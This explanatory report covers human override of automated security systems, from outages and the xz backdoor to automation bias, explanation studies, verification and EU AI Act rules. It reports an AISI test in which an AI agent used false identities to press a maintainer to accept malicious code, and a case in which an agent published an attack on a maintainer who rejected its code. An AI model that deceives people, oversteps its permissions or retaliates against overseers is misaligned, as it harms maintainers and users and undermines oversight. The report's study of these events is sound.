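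Automated systems had built and distributed the malicious versions like any others. Reading the project's public source code wouldn't have been enough to find the backdoor, because one essential part was only in the downloadable releases and most of the rest was disguised as test data. The backdoor also stayed inactive when it detected certain tools for examining programs.

Still, Valgrind helped, because its errors correctly indicated that something was wrong. The second malicious version included changes meant to make those errors go away, and the contributor responsible had even discussed these "fixes" on mailing lists. Freund's contribution was to keep looking for a cause when an innocent explanation was available.

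He also had several weeks to notice the symptoms, since the first malicious version had been out for about a month. Most of the Linux distributions that had adopted the affected versions had used them only in pre-release editions, so his warning came before the backdoor reached most ordinary servers. Someone else might have found the backdoor later, but the contributor was already removing the symptoms that had revealed it.

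People were also part of the reason the backdoor got in. Freund thought the contributor was probably directly involved rather than the victim of a hacked account. If so, the project had trusted an attacker with the power to change its software. Other people had presumably used the pre-release editions for weeks without investigating the slow logins.

### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026, a maintainer of another open-source project rejected malicious code proposed by an AI agent. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could solve a hacking exercise, and had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In this case, the most serious, the agent used false identities to press the maintainer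 to accept the code.

Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student, had warned the maintainer about the code. NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student* reports that he stood by his warning when other accounts insisted he was mistaken. He began to doubt himself, but he ran the code in an isolated environment, used an AI model to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*.

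The conditions were much better than those faced by Anthropic's testers, who approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown. Demir was looking at one suspicious change and had a safe way to test it. The maintainer could also take as long as necessary, because the project wouldn't include the code until someone accepted it. The harm from delay, *D* in the earlier formula, was therefore close to zero.

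AISI's monitoring raised an alarm on 28 July, three days after the unauthorised behaviour began. Staff started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped all the runs within an hour. That ended the agent's attempts but wouldn't have removed the malicious code from the project if the maintainer had already accepted it. The maintainer's refusal therefore probably prevented harm, although nobody can say how many users would have installed the code before someone found it.

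No security software had approved the change, so the maintainer didn't, strictly speaking, override an automated security decision. The case supports having a person approve important changes that can wait, but it provides little evidence on whether people should reverse the decisions of security software.

AISI warned that in several cases the difference between failure and success was small and depended on human vigilance rather than a reliable technical barrier. A maintainer who was tired or had trusted the false identities might have accepted the code. In a later analysis, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm even when a model behaves unexpectedly.

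Reviewers may face pressure even when there is no security attack. Matplotlib, a tool for drawing charts with about 130 million downloads a month, requires any new code to involve a human who can show that they understand the change. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a volunteer maintainer's own account, describes what happened after the maintainer closed an AI agent's proposal in February 2026: the agent published an article attacking the maintainer's character. The maintainer doesn't claim that the code was malicious, so this wasn't a prevented attack. But volunteers who expect personal abuse for refusing code may refuse less of it, and an attacker could exploit that.

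### When blocking harms its owner

An attacker can sometimes turn an automated defence against the organisation that runs it. Data crosses the internet in packets, and the sender fills in the return address on each one. If an online shop's software blocks every address that seems to send hostile packets, an attacker can send some with the address of the shop's payment provider, and the software might then block the provider.

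The packets really are hostile, but the software is wrong about who sent them, so getting better at recognizing hostile packets doesn't solve this. The trick works only if the software acts on evidence that the attacker can fake. Many kinds of connection require the sender to receive a reply before continuing, and an attacker using someone else's address usually won't receive it. Waiting for this exchange before blocking anyone makes the trick much harder to carry out.

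Account lockouts have a similar weakness, and the attacker doesn't even need to forge an address. A rule that locks an account after ten wrong passwords prevents endless guessing, but it also lets anyone who can reach the sign-in page and knows an employee's username lock that employee out.

The shop's staff know that losing the payment provider would stop all sales, and that the provider is unlikely to have started attacking them. But they may not be watching when the software blocks the provider, so they have to build this knowledge into it beforehand. They can list addresses it may not block without approval, make blocks expire, or limit the number of blocks per hour. Each limit also helps a real attacker somewhat. For example, if the payment provider is on the list, the software would need approval to block an intruder who had taken over the provider's computers.

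Suppose a company has 2,000 laptops and lets its security software isolate up to 40 an hour without approval. If false evidence makes every laptop look infected and each mistaken isolation costs $500, the limit reduces the immediate loss from $1 million to $20,000. But if the infection is real, the other 1,960 laptops stay connected while the software waits for approval.

In the earlier model, a 15-minute wait lets about 39% of attacks finish. If a finished attack would cost $5 million, waiting is better as long as fewer than about a third of such mass alarms are real. If it would cost $50 million, waiting is better only if fewer than about 5% are. The company should set the limit based on how much it could lose, and make sure someone notices quickly when the limit is reached.

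After its outage, AWS said it would adopt a limit of this kind, capping how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when health checks fail. The software had acted on misleading evidence in much the same way, though no attacker had forged it. A cap limits the damage whatever the reason for the mistake.

AWS's customer support system also blocked legitimate customers for almost three hours that night, when many of them needed help. AWS had designed the system to keep working if the program that supplied account details failed to respond, but the program instead returned invalid information, which caused the system to block them.

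### What the successes have in common

In each of these cases, people noticed the problem because something unusual happened, such as a slow login or a service that stopped working, not because they were checking every automated decision in turn. They then used information that the software lacked or hadn't used. For example, AWS's engineers knew about the network delays, and Demir could see what the code did when he ran it.

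They also had time, and none of them had to beat an intruder who could move to another machine in 27 seconds. Freund had weeks and the maintainer had no deadline. AWS's engineers took hours, which was damaging but still worthwhile because the outage wasn't going to end by itself.

Someone also had the authority and the means to act. The maintainer could refuse the code, and AWS's engineers could switch off automatic removal. McAfee's customers had the authority to reverse the faulty update, but many had lost the connection they needed to do it remotely. During the Irish ransomware attack, Beaumont Hospital's staff had an alert and the time and ability to act on it, and they blocked the attackers.

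Freund and the maintainer both acted against something that others had accepted or wanted to accept. If they had been wrong, they would probably have wasted some work and delayed a release. Their successes are much weaker support for letting staff release machines that security software has isolated, where mistakes can do far more harm.

A collection of successful interventions can't show how often interventions succeed. Suppose people intervene 1,000 times, preventing serious harm in 100 cases and wasting time or doing damage in the other 900. If one in ten of the successes becomes public but only one in 300 of the failures does, the published record will contain ten successes and three failures. The published success rate would be 77%, compared with a true rate of 10%.

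The record can also undercount successful interventions, because a company has to explain a disaster but may never learn that an analyst's routine block prevented one. AWS lists only seven public summaries of major incidents from August 2019 to October 2025, and its engineers must have intervened far more often. Most smaller interventions, helpful or not, leave no public record.

The companies' own accounts also warrant some caution. CrowdStrike and AWS had the best evidence about what went wrong, but both had customers to reassure, and neither company's report compares its engineers' decisions with what other engineers might have done. No comparable report exists for backdoors that people missed or chose to ignore.

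## Can people oversee decisions they do not understand?

A person overseeing security software may be unable to judge a decision because there isn't enough time, the software's reasoning is impossible to follow, or nobody can tell even afterwards whether the decision was right. These problems can occur separately. One analyst may understand why software isolated a laptop but have 400 other alerts waiting, while another may have all afternoon and still not know why a neural network gave a file a score of 0.97.

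If time is the problem, software can do the slow parts of the check. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI companion that researchers built inside a working security operations centre, where analysts repeatedly searched several separate systems for evidence about alerts. The companion gathers the evidence and drafts a report, and the analyst decides. Two researchers first tried it on their own alerts, and experienced analysts could then choose to use it for four months. The companion saves time only if analysts don't repeat its searches, so they have to trust that it hasn't left anything out.

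Extra time doesn't help much when the result is unclear. Suppose one firewall setting carries a 5% chance of a breach each year and another carries 10%. If two companies each try a different one, there is about an 86% chance that neither has a breach in the first year, and they learn almost nothing about which setting is better. They need a faster test, such as a practice attack on both settings.

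People can also learn the wrong lesson when results arrive late. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) had 26 people play a naval battle game with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence. Players decided once a minute how many aircraft to send to each. The timing of the defence affected the score most, but after a bad game players often delayed their attack and left their defence unchanged. The study was small. Its players could see the score during the game, so a security team that learns of a breach months later would probably find it harder to work out which decision caused it.

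### Why people stop checking

Complacency means watching an automated system less closely than necessary because it usually works. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias and concluded that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't overcome it.

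Automation bias leads people to miss problems that the software hasn't flagged, and to follow its advice when the advice is wrong. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, training and instructions can't prevent it, and it affects teams as well as individuals. Telling analysts to stay alert or adding a second reviewer may therefore help less than a manager expects.

People can drift into skipping checks even when the checks are worthwhile. Suppose a ten-minute check costs $10 of an analyst's time, and one decision in 1,000 contains an error that would cost $50,000. The expected loss is $50 per decision, so checking pays for itself if it catches at least one in five errors. But at least 999 of every 1,000 checks find nothing, and they feel like wasted effort to the analyst.

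Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, cites older experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Software therefore has to raise the alarm, and she asks who will notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. People can probably also tick a "reviewed" box on an alert form without taking in what the alert says.

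### Out of practice when it matters

Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Her central irony is that designers automate a job because they think operators are unreliable, then leave the operators with whatever the designers couldn't automate, which is often the hardest part.

She thought that without practice, people's physical control gets clumsier and their knowledge becomes harder to recall. Classroom theory doesn't replace what people learn by trying things and seeing what happens. She worried that the automated plants of her day were relying on former manual operators, whose successors would never learn the same skills. The child-welfare screeners who caught faulty scores in Allegheny County had also learned their job before the software arrived.

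Operators also need to know what is currently happening. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An analyst woken by the software at 3 a.m. has to start without this preparation.

As the software improves, analysts get less practice. If it handles all but ten serious incidents a year and 20 analysts share those ten, each analyst handles one every two years on average. Bainbridge suggests letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, training them on a simulator. A security team could do something similar by hiding the software's verdict on some routine alerts until the analyst has reached her own. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge would teach general strategies instead of set responses. She adds that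 the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, which could use up some of the savings that justified automating.

Boredom can also cause overrides. Bainbridge knew of a plant where operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. She took this as a sign of how much people value using their skills, but an operator who takes control for that reason has no particular evidence that the machine is wrong.

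Even with practice, people can't respond fast enough to some failures. Bainbridge says that where a failure takes only seconds, a reliable automatic response is necessary, and that if nobody can build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant shouldn't be built. She argues from industrial experience and earlier research, so her paper doesn't show how quickly a security analyst loses skill.

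### Do explanations help?

An obvious way to help people follow the software's reasoning is to have the software explain it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in the experiments that seemed to support this, the AI alone did better than both the people alone and the people and AI together. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would therefore have raised their accuracy, whether or not they understood it any better.

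They therefore recruited 1,626 people for three tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and how confident it was. Some also saw an explanation, such as highlights on the words that had most influenced the recommendation.

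On the beer reviews, people alone got 82% right and the AI alone got 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score got 89%, and those who also saw an explanation of its choice got 88%, not a significant difference. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. Explanations written by a human expert did no better overall.

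The book reviews were an exception, because explaining the AI's choice improved accuracy by 5% on the reviews the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these mistakes were obvious to people, who may have learned to rely on the AI less.

A persuasive explanation lowers both *h*, the share of wrong decisions people override, and *f*, the share of right ones. In the earlier example, software got 200 of 10,000 decisions wrong, and people overrode 60% of the wrong decisions and 3% of the right ones. If explanations cut those rates to 30% and 1%, people would make 196 fewer harmful overrides and 60 fewer useful ones. Results would improve unless a useful override prevents more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a harmful one causes. Explanations can therefore improve results on average while making people worse at their job of catching the software's mistakes.

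### Explanations of security alerts

Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, gave 57 people the same 20 intrusion alerts from drones, each with a detector's verdict. The researchers chose the alerts so that 14 verdicts were right and six were wrong. A third of the participants saw only the verdict, a third could explore a dashboard of explanations, and a third could ask a chatbot about the same evidence.

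People were 62% accurate without explanations, 74% with the dashboard and 71% with the chatbot. Someone who accepted every verdict from the detector would have scored 70%, so people did worse than the detector without explanations and about as well with the chatbot.

When participants' first answer was right and the detector was wrong, they kept their answer 57% of the time without explanations, 29% with the dashboard, and 11% with the chatbot. They rated the chatbot slightly more useful than the dashboard.

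If participants could only accept or reject each verdict, the averages for accuracy and agreement give rough values for *h* and *f*:

| Help available | Wrong verdicts rejected (*h*) | Right verdicts rejected (*f*) |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 1.8 of 6 (30%) | 3.4 of 14 (24%) |
| Dashboard | 1.8 of 6 (30%) | 1 of 14 (7%) |
| Chatbot | 1.2 of 6 (20%) | 1 of 14 (7%) |

On this reading, explanations helped mainly by stopping people from rejecting correct verdicts. The dashboard row is hard to reconcile with the fall from 57% to 29%, unless the dashboard also led people to reject some wrong verdicts they would otherwise have accepted. The participants had experience with AI but weren't security analysts, and the detector was wrong 30% of the time, which makes it much less accurate than the ones that isolate laptops.

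Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, studied 12 working analysts and 12 graduate students. They sorted alerts with 65% accuracy when they saw only a confidence display, 71% with a short written reason, and 78% with a counterfactual, which describes what would have changed the recommendation (for example, the sender's address not being on a list of known threats). Accuracy was highest, at 82%, with a confidence display and an optional written reason.

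These results look encouraging, but each figure is based on only 96 decisions, and Rajhans doesn't separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong, so the higher scores could mean that people understood more or just that they agreed with the AI more. Participants always had some kind of explanation or confidence display. Rajhans also works for a security vendor, and the paper's reference list misattributes at least one well-known study.

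The effect of an explanation also depends on who reads it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases in which the AI wrongly disagreed with a participant's first choice. Written explanations led people without AI experience to switch to the wrong answer 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for people with experience. Bar charts led the experienced group to switch 59.0% of the time. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants liked the explanations and looked at them, but the explanations didn't significantly change how much of the AI's advice they accepted.

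*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of the field, cites research in which people treated the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. It proposes making users actively check recommendations, for instance by asking them why one might be wrong. *ContextBuddy* (2025) warns that delaying the AI's advice to make people think first may cause experienced analysts to rely on it too little. Its designers instead show analysts evidence for and against each type of event, without a recommendation. This may well improve an analyst's judgement, but the analyst still makes the decision, so it doesn't help when software has already acted.

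### Confidence scores and confident wording

A confidence score is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the alerts with a score of 70% are real attacks. Bansal and colleagues calibrated their AI's scores on the review tasks before showing them to anyone. Nguyen and colleagues chose some alerts on which the detector was confident but wrong, so that people couldn't simply follow the score.

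Even with a calibrated score, an analyst needs a threshold for acting, and the right one depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, give an example where a missed attack does ten times as much harm as a false alarm. By the same rule as for overrides, an analyst should investigate anything above 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. Many people would probably close an alert marked "20% likely", even though it is above that threshold. Chowdhury and Tanvir propose showing a recommendation based on the threshold next to the score. They tested this only in a simulation, which assumed that analysts who saw raw scores would act only at 70% or above. Those simulated analysts missed more attacks, but that follows almost directly from the assumption, so the simulation doesn't show how real analysts behave.

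Wording may matter too. Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, report that people sorting alerts in a simulated security operations centre accepted advice more readily when it was worded assertively. They also report that people who saw a misleading recommendation early kept overriding the software after it had improved. That is plausible, but the paper gives no sample size or statistical tests. It also states that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so it is unclear how only some of them could have seen an early error.

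### Asking the machine why

Geer demanded interrogatability, meaning that people should be able to ask an algorithm why it decided as it did. That demand looks weaker after these experiments, because people who got an answer often became more willing to accept a wrong decision. Being able to ask is therefore not enough reason to trust the software, although Geer presented it only as a necessary condition.

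But the experiments tested explanations that people used while judging one case after another. An engineer who asks the next day why software blocked the payroll program has more time and already knows the block was a mistake. What she learns may let her fix a rule that would otherwise cause thousands more mistaken blocks. Geer's demand seems reasonable for this kind of repair.

An explanation also has to reflect how the software actually reached its decision. Nguyen and colleagues describe a test that replaces the features an explanation names as most important with other realistic values, then measures how far the detector's score falls. If the score drops from 0.97 to 0.30, those features mattered. A drop to only 0.96 means the explanation named the wrong causes, even if it sounds sensible.

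### Checking the result instead

Bainbridge argued that if a computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, nobody can check in real time whether it is following its rules correctly. A person can at most judge, at what she called a "meta-level", whether the computer's decisions are acceptable. She doubted even this, because if human judgement isn't good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear how a person would know which ones to accept.

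People can sometimes oversee decisions they don't understand, because a result is often easier to check than the reasoning behind it. An online shop's administrator who can't follow how an AI system wrote a patch can still repeat the attack to see whether the patch blocks it, then place a test order to see whether the shop still works.

People can also set limits without understanding the decisions made within them. A company might ban its software from ever locking both of the company's emergency accounts, and have a separate, simpler program enforce the ban. Enforcing it doesn't require anyone to know why the software tried to lock them.

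A company can estimate how often its software is wrong by auditing a random sample of the software's decisions. If an auditor examines 300 of 10,000 decisions and correctly finds no errors, the company can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. But there could still be nearly 100 errors among the 10,000 decisions. If five of the decisions were disastrous, the sample had only a 14% chance of including any of them, and an auditor who recognises 60% of such errors would have about a 9% chance of finding at least one. Auditors should therefore examine more of the decisions that could do the most damage, even if this makes the overall error rate harder to estimate.

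### A policy too large to read

A formal verification tool can go further than a sample, because it can prove that a configuration meets a stated rule in every possible case. Suppose a company has 3,000 rules about who may open its stored files. A request succeeds if at least one rule allows it and no rule denies it. Three of the rules are:

- Employees may read any file.
- Anyone may read files in the "brochures" folder.
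- People without a company account may not read files marked "internal".

Each rule looks sensible, but nobody can hold all 3,000 in mind. The company wants to know only whether the policy obeys one rule, "no public access". For the tool, this becomes a question about whether any request *r* exists for which

allowed(*r*) and not employee(*r*)

Testing every possible request is impractical. If a request has 50 yes-or-no properties, there are about 1.1 quadrillion combinations, and testing a million per second would take almost 36 years. The tool instead treats the rules as logical statements and searches for a request that satisfies both conditions, ruling out large groups of combinations at once.

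Here it finds an example in which a stranger asks for a price list that is in the brochures folder and that nobody has marked "internal". The second rule allows the request, and the third doesn't deny it. A manager who has never read the policy can understand that example and decide whether it matters.

Suppose the company changes the third rule to deny every request from people without an account. That rule now blocks those requests, whatever the other 2,999 rules allow. The tool can prove, without checking the other 49 properties, that no public request succeeds. This lets someone oversee the whole policy in one important respect while understanding hardly any of it.

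### Where the checks fail

The proof covers only the rule that somebody thought to write. A policy that locks out everyone, including a doctor who needs her patient's records, satisfies "no public access". So does a policy that lets every employee read the payroll, even though a thief who signs in with a clerk's stolen password could then read it too.

The definition of "public" can also be wrong. Suppose a tool classifies a policy as public only if a single rule opens files to every internet address. If one rule opened them to half of all addresses and another rule opened them to the other half, the tool would approve the policy even though anyone could read the files. The company can add requirements, such as always letting doctors on duty open their patients' records, but it has to think of them first. People with local knowledge are probably more useful for writing these requirements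 than for reading the 3,000 rules.

Checks on results can also come too late. If a change exposes customer records at 9 a.m. and the company looks for exposed files at midnight, strangers have 15 hours to copy them. Hiding the files again doesn't recover the copies. The company can avoid this delay by proving, before a policy change takes effect, that it won't expose records, but it needs a new proof for each change.

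A checking tool may also share the errors of what it checks, a version of the blind-spot problem that Ghanem described. If one AI model writes the access policy and also translates "no public access" into logic, it might treat former contractors as employees both times. CrowdStrike's release checker passed the faulty July 2024 update because it relied on the same wrong assumption, that Falcon would supply 21 values.

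The tool and the policy may also rely on the same list of folders, in which case the proof will not cover any folder the list omits. An engineer without an account could look for exposed files from outside the company, using a separate search of its internet addresses. She might find the omitted folder, although she can try only a tiny share of the requests that the proof covers.

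## How can the power to override be arranged, and what do laws require?

An organisation that can't monitor every automated decision can still decide in advance which ones its staff may reverse, how quickly, and whose agreement they need. The most important choice is whether the software acts before or after a person reviews the decision, which should depend mainly on whether the action can be undone.

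### Acting first or asking first

Letting software lock an account without approval stops an attack from finishing while a request waits in a queue, and the help desk can unlock the account if the lock was a mistake. Requiring a person's approval before the software deletes a mailbox that has no backup prevents a mistake that nobody can undo. The case for this division is based on waiting-time calculations and practitioners' judgement, not on a trial with real security teams.

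An organisation can often split an action that is both urgent and permanent into two steps. For example, software can freeze a mailbox within a second, and a person can decide the next morning whether to delete it.

Reversal also has to work when it is needed, which it didn't for many of McAfee's customers in 2010. A company that lets software isolate machines should practise releasing one, preferably without help from the person who set up the system.

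Approval loses much of its value when requests are frequent, as they were for Anthropic's paid testers. Computer Weekly's opinion piece *Assume autonomy* calls a disengaged analyst who approves decisions without context an "operational liability", but it contains no data.

*Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking every action loses the speed of automation, while checking too few lets errors build up. It suggests that AI agents flag the decisions they are least sure of, but leaves the details as an unsolved design problem. This approach can miss some of the worst mistakes, because a system may be confident when it makes them. The software that emptied AWS's directory entry in 2025 had already checked that its list was newer than the one in use, so it would probably have flagged nothing.

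A staged rollout limits the damage from unforeseen faults, and would very probably have done so for CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024. It works much better for new blocks than for new exemptions. If a rule wrongly blocks the payroll program on the first ten computers, someone complains within the hour, but an exemption that wrongly lets malware run causes no visible problem until an attack occurs. If each computer has a 1% chance per year of such an attack, a week's trial on ten computers has about a 0.2% chance of revealing the problem.

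### Exceptions, second people and records

An expiry date is meant to stop an exception from staying open after it is no longer needed. If staff add 20 exceptions a month and each one lapses after a month, about 20 are open at any time. But if staff renew 95% of them each time they are due to expire, the average exception lasts 20 months and about 400 are open. Renewal should therefore take some effort, such as naming the program that would stop working. For a few exceptions, including the emergency accounts that Microsoft tells customers to exempt from its sign-in rules, a regular review is safer than automatic expiry.

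Requiring a second person to agree protects against an impostor who fools one employee, or an intruder who has taken over one administrator's account. In the earlier example, each help-desk worker wrongly agreed 3% of the time, and an impostor who called ten times had a 26% chance of success. If two workers who judge independently must both agree, the chance falls to about 0.9%. If the second worker sees the first one's approval and goes along with it half the time, the chance is about 14%.

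The second worker should therefore do a separate check, such as phoning the employee on a number already on file. This takes time, and there may be no second worker at 3 a.m., so it makes sense only for dangerous overrides, such as releasing a server, exempting a whole department or removing an administrator's second proof of identity.

An organisation can keep a log to find out whether its overrides help. For each override, staff can record what the software decided, what evidence they had and why they disagreed. A few weeks later, someone else can add whether the software's decision was wrong.

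Scoring only the overrides leaves out the mistakes that people failed to correct. The earlier team made 414 overrides in 10,000 decisions, of which 120 were useful and 294 harmful. If an auditor also checks 500 of the 9,586 decisions that people left alone and finds four errors, that suggests about 77 missed errors in total. People would then have corrected roughly 61% of the software's mistakes and overturned 3% of its right decisions. With only four errors in the sample, the true share of mistakes corrected could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 85%.

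If analysts expect managers to use the scores to reprimand them for every harmful override, they may stop making useful ones too, as judges facing re-election seem to have done. The log is probably better for finding which kinds of decision people improve than for ranking individuals.

### How much autonomy security managers accept

Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Autonomy*, interviewed 27 security experts, mostly senior managers, about how far they would let AI act alone. The experts weighed how well AI suited the task, how much they trusted it, how much harm a mistake could do and whether someone could reverse it. When an attack would be costly and the response was reversible, they preferred to risk AI acting too quickly and have someone undo the action later. They were more reluctant to let AI act alone when the result was permanent.

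Their examples fell into five levels:

| What the AI does | Tasks the experts suggested |
|---|---|
| Supports a decision | Drafting policies, summarising information about risks |
| Proposes an action for approval | Patching and isolating machines in major incidents |
| Acts unless a person vetoes | Tasks with far-reaching or hard-to-reverse effects |
| Acts and informs a person | Penetration testing, configuring firewalls |
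| Acts without informing anyone | Assigning and checking user privileges, continuous monitoring |

Some of these choices are hard to reconcile with the experts' own reasoning. They wanted to approve isolation themselves in a major incident, when delay may do the most harm and most isolations are still reversible. One expert noted that ransomware sometimes breaks out less than an hour after the first infection, but also reported having relatively little trust in systems that act autonomously.

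The last row is more worrying, because nobody is likely to report access that the software grants by mistake. Letting software decide user privileges without telling anyone seems unwise unless someone audits a sample of its decisions.

Interviews can show what managers would accept, but not whether their chosen arrangement would work. Most of the uses were still hypothetical for these experts, and seven of them said they didn't trust AI. Several said they would start a new tool on minor tasks, watch it closely and give it more freedom as it proved reliable. That is sensible, although a good record on minor tasks is little evidence of how the tool would handle rare, serious ones.

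### Four states and a probability

*SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) combines several of these choices in one scheme for AI agents that defend networks. It borrows the idea of an "operational design domain" from self-driving cars, where it means the conditions in which a car may drive itself. A security agent's domain specifies which assets it may touch, when it may act, how sensitive the data may be and which responses it may use.

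A company could let its agent isolate ordinary laptops during normal operation but forbid it from revoking every employee's credentials. When there is strong evidence of ransomware, the company could temporarily let the agent take further actions, such as isolating a production server.

The agent is always in one of four control states:

| State | What the agent may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Propose an action and wait for a person | A response plan awaits an analyst's approval |
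| Reversible automated | Act, if someone can undo the action within a set time | The agent quarantines a machine |
| High-impact automated | Take serious actions that people authorised beforehand and must review afterwards | The agent freezes the account that a critical program uses |
| Halt | Almost nothing | The agent is suspended |

Alarms, overrides and failed updates can move it from one state to another. The scheme also requires two people to approve the most serious actions, such as those affecting customer-facing systems.

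Its most useful idea is to replace the statement that "a human oversees the system" with a probability:

*P* = probability that a qualified person can override within the time limit, given the control state and the time

A company would estimate *P* from its records of how quickly staff acknowledge alerts, whether the override controls work and who is on call. Suppose a qualified analyst in drills responds within ten minutes 95% of the time on weekdays and 60% at night, and the controls work in 98% of tests. If the analyst's response and the working of the controls are independent, *P* is about 93% on weekdays and 59% at night.

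At night, the company would do better to allow the agent only reversible actions than to put it in the advisory state. Analysts who are too slow to reverse an action would also be too slow to approve one.

*P* measures whether someone can step in, but not whether stepping in helps. An analyst who released every isolated machine within a minute would score close to 100%. Giving more employees the power to override would also raise *P*, but it would give impostors more people to call and try to deceive. A company would also need to know how often its overrides are right.

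Kang and colleagues also use *P* to examine who was responsible after an incident. Their score for the organisation that deployed the agent is

*L* = *a* × (1 if the action was outside the domain) + *b* × (1 − *P*) + *c* × (1 if the organisation broke the safe-harbour conditions)

The seven safe-harbour conditions include independent testing, logs that the agent can't rewrite, and rehearsed overrides and rollbacks. If all three weights are 1 and the organisation met the conditions, an action outside the domain scores 1.07 on a weekday and 1.41 at night. The organisation would bear more responsibility for the same mistake at night because it had let the agent run when people were less able to correct it. Kang and colleagues don't intend the score to set damages, and they don't propose legal immunity for organisations that meet the conditions.

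They tried the scheme on two imagined incidents. In the first, an agent sees files being renamed rapidly on an important server, suspects ransomware and cuts the server off, but the cause is an approved migration. The organisation passes the checks on evidence, response time and rollback but fails the check on the domain, because nobody had told the agent about the migration.

In the second, computer clocks drift after maintenance, so employees' one-time sign-in codes stop working. The agent mistakes the failed sign-ins for an attack and revokes credentials across the whole organisation. People learn of the revocation only afterwards, so the organisation also fails on human oversight. Kang and colleagues would remove this power by default and have the agent use milder responses, such as limiting the rate of sign-in attempts.

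The first incident also shows that the states are hard to apply. The agent freezes a program's account on a critical server. The scheme's definitions list this as an example of a high-impact action, yet Kang and colleagues treat the whole response as reversible. A company in a hurry could easily make the same mistake, and the agent would then act without the stricter safeguards.

Attackers could also exploit the safeguards. After the second incident, the scheme would put the agent in the advisory or halt state whenever someone had set a maintenance flag, so an intruder who could set that flag could disarm the agent. Kang and colleagues recognise that attackers will target the safeguards, but their evaluation didn't include such an attacker.

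The pass and fail results come from applying the rules to these two stories. Nobody has measured whether the scheme reduces losses in a working security operations centre, and Kang and colleagues say that its thresholds and weights would need to be adjusted to fit real data.

### Agents with adjustable priorities

If an agent repeatedly makes decisions that its operators dislike, changing its priorities may work better than overriding the decisions one by one. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to change an agent's priorities without retraining it.

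The agent had learned to defend a simulated network by reinforcement learning. At each step it gives every possible action a probability. The researchers built a second policy that favours one of three priorities (confidentiality, integrity or availability) and mixed the two:

probability of an action = (1 − *m*) × probability under the original policy + *m* × probability under the priority policy

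Suppose the original agent has a 10% chance of restoring the database server next, and a policy that puts confidentiality first has a 70% chance. With *m* at 0.5, the combined policy has a 40% chance. An operator can change *m* during an attack.

On a network of 16 machines, the original agent never took the actions that protected the database, front-end and authentication servers. This isn't surprising, because the researchers had deliberately left those servers out of its training reward. With *m* at 1, the agent chose actions that fitted the selected priority almost every time, but it protected the rest of the network less well. The close fit was nearly guaranteed, because the researchers used the same kind of scoring to build the priority policy and to judge it.

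Agents that had learned the priorities in training did well on a larger network of 16 machines, where 91% of their actions fit the priority. On the largest networks, however, the priorities again had almost no effect on their actions. The mixing method kept working on networks of up to 61 machines.

In an adaptive version, the agent followed the operator's priority only while one of the relevant servers was under attack. This cut losses of confidentiality or integrity to near zero within 20 steps, but was less successful with availability. The agent always reacted at least one step late because it switched only after an attacker had hit a server.

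The researchers chose the priorities themselves, and the experiments didn't test whether real operators could express what they want as a setting between 0 and 1. Changing that setting resembles writing an exemption, because it affects decisions the agent hasn't made yet. An intruder who could switch the agent's priority from confidentiality to availability might find the data much easier to steal. The setting therefore needs the same protections as other broad overrides, including a log and a second person's approval.

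### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The best-known legal requirement for human override is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people responsible must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

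- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely.

When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement would be disproportionate.

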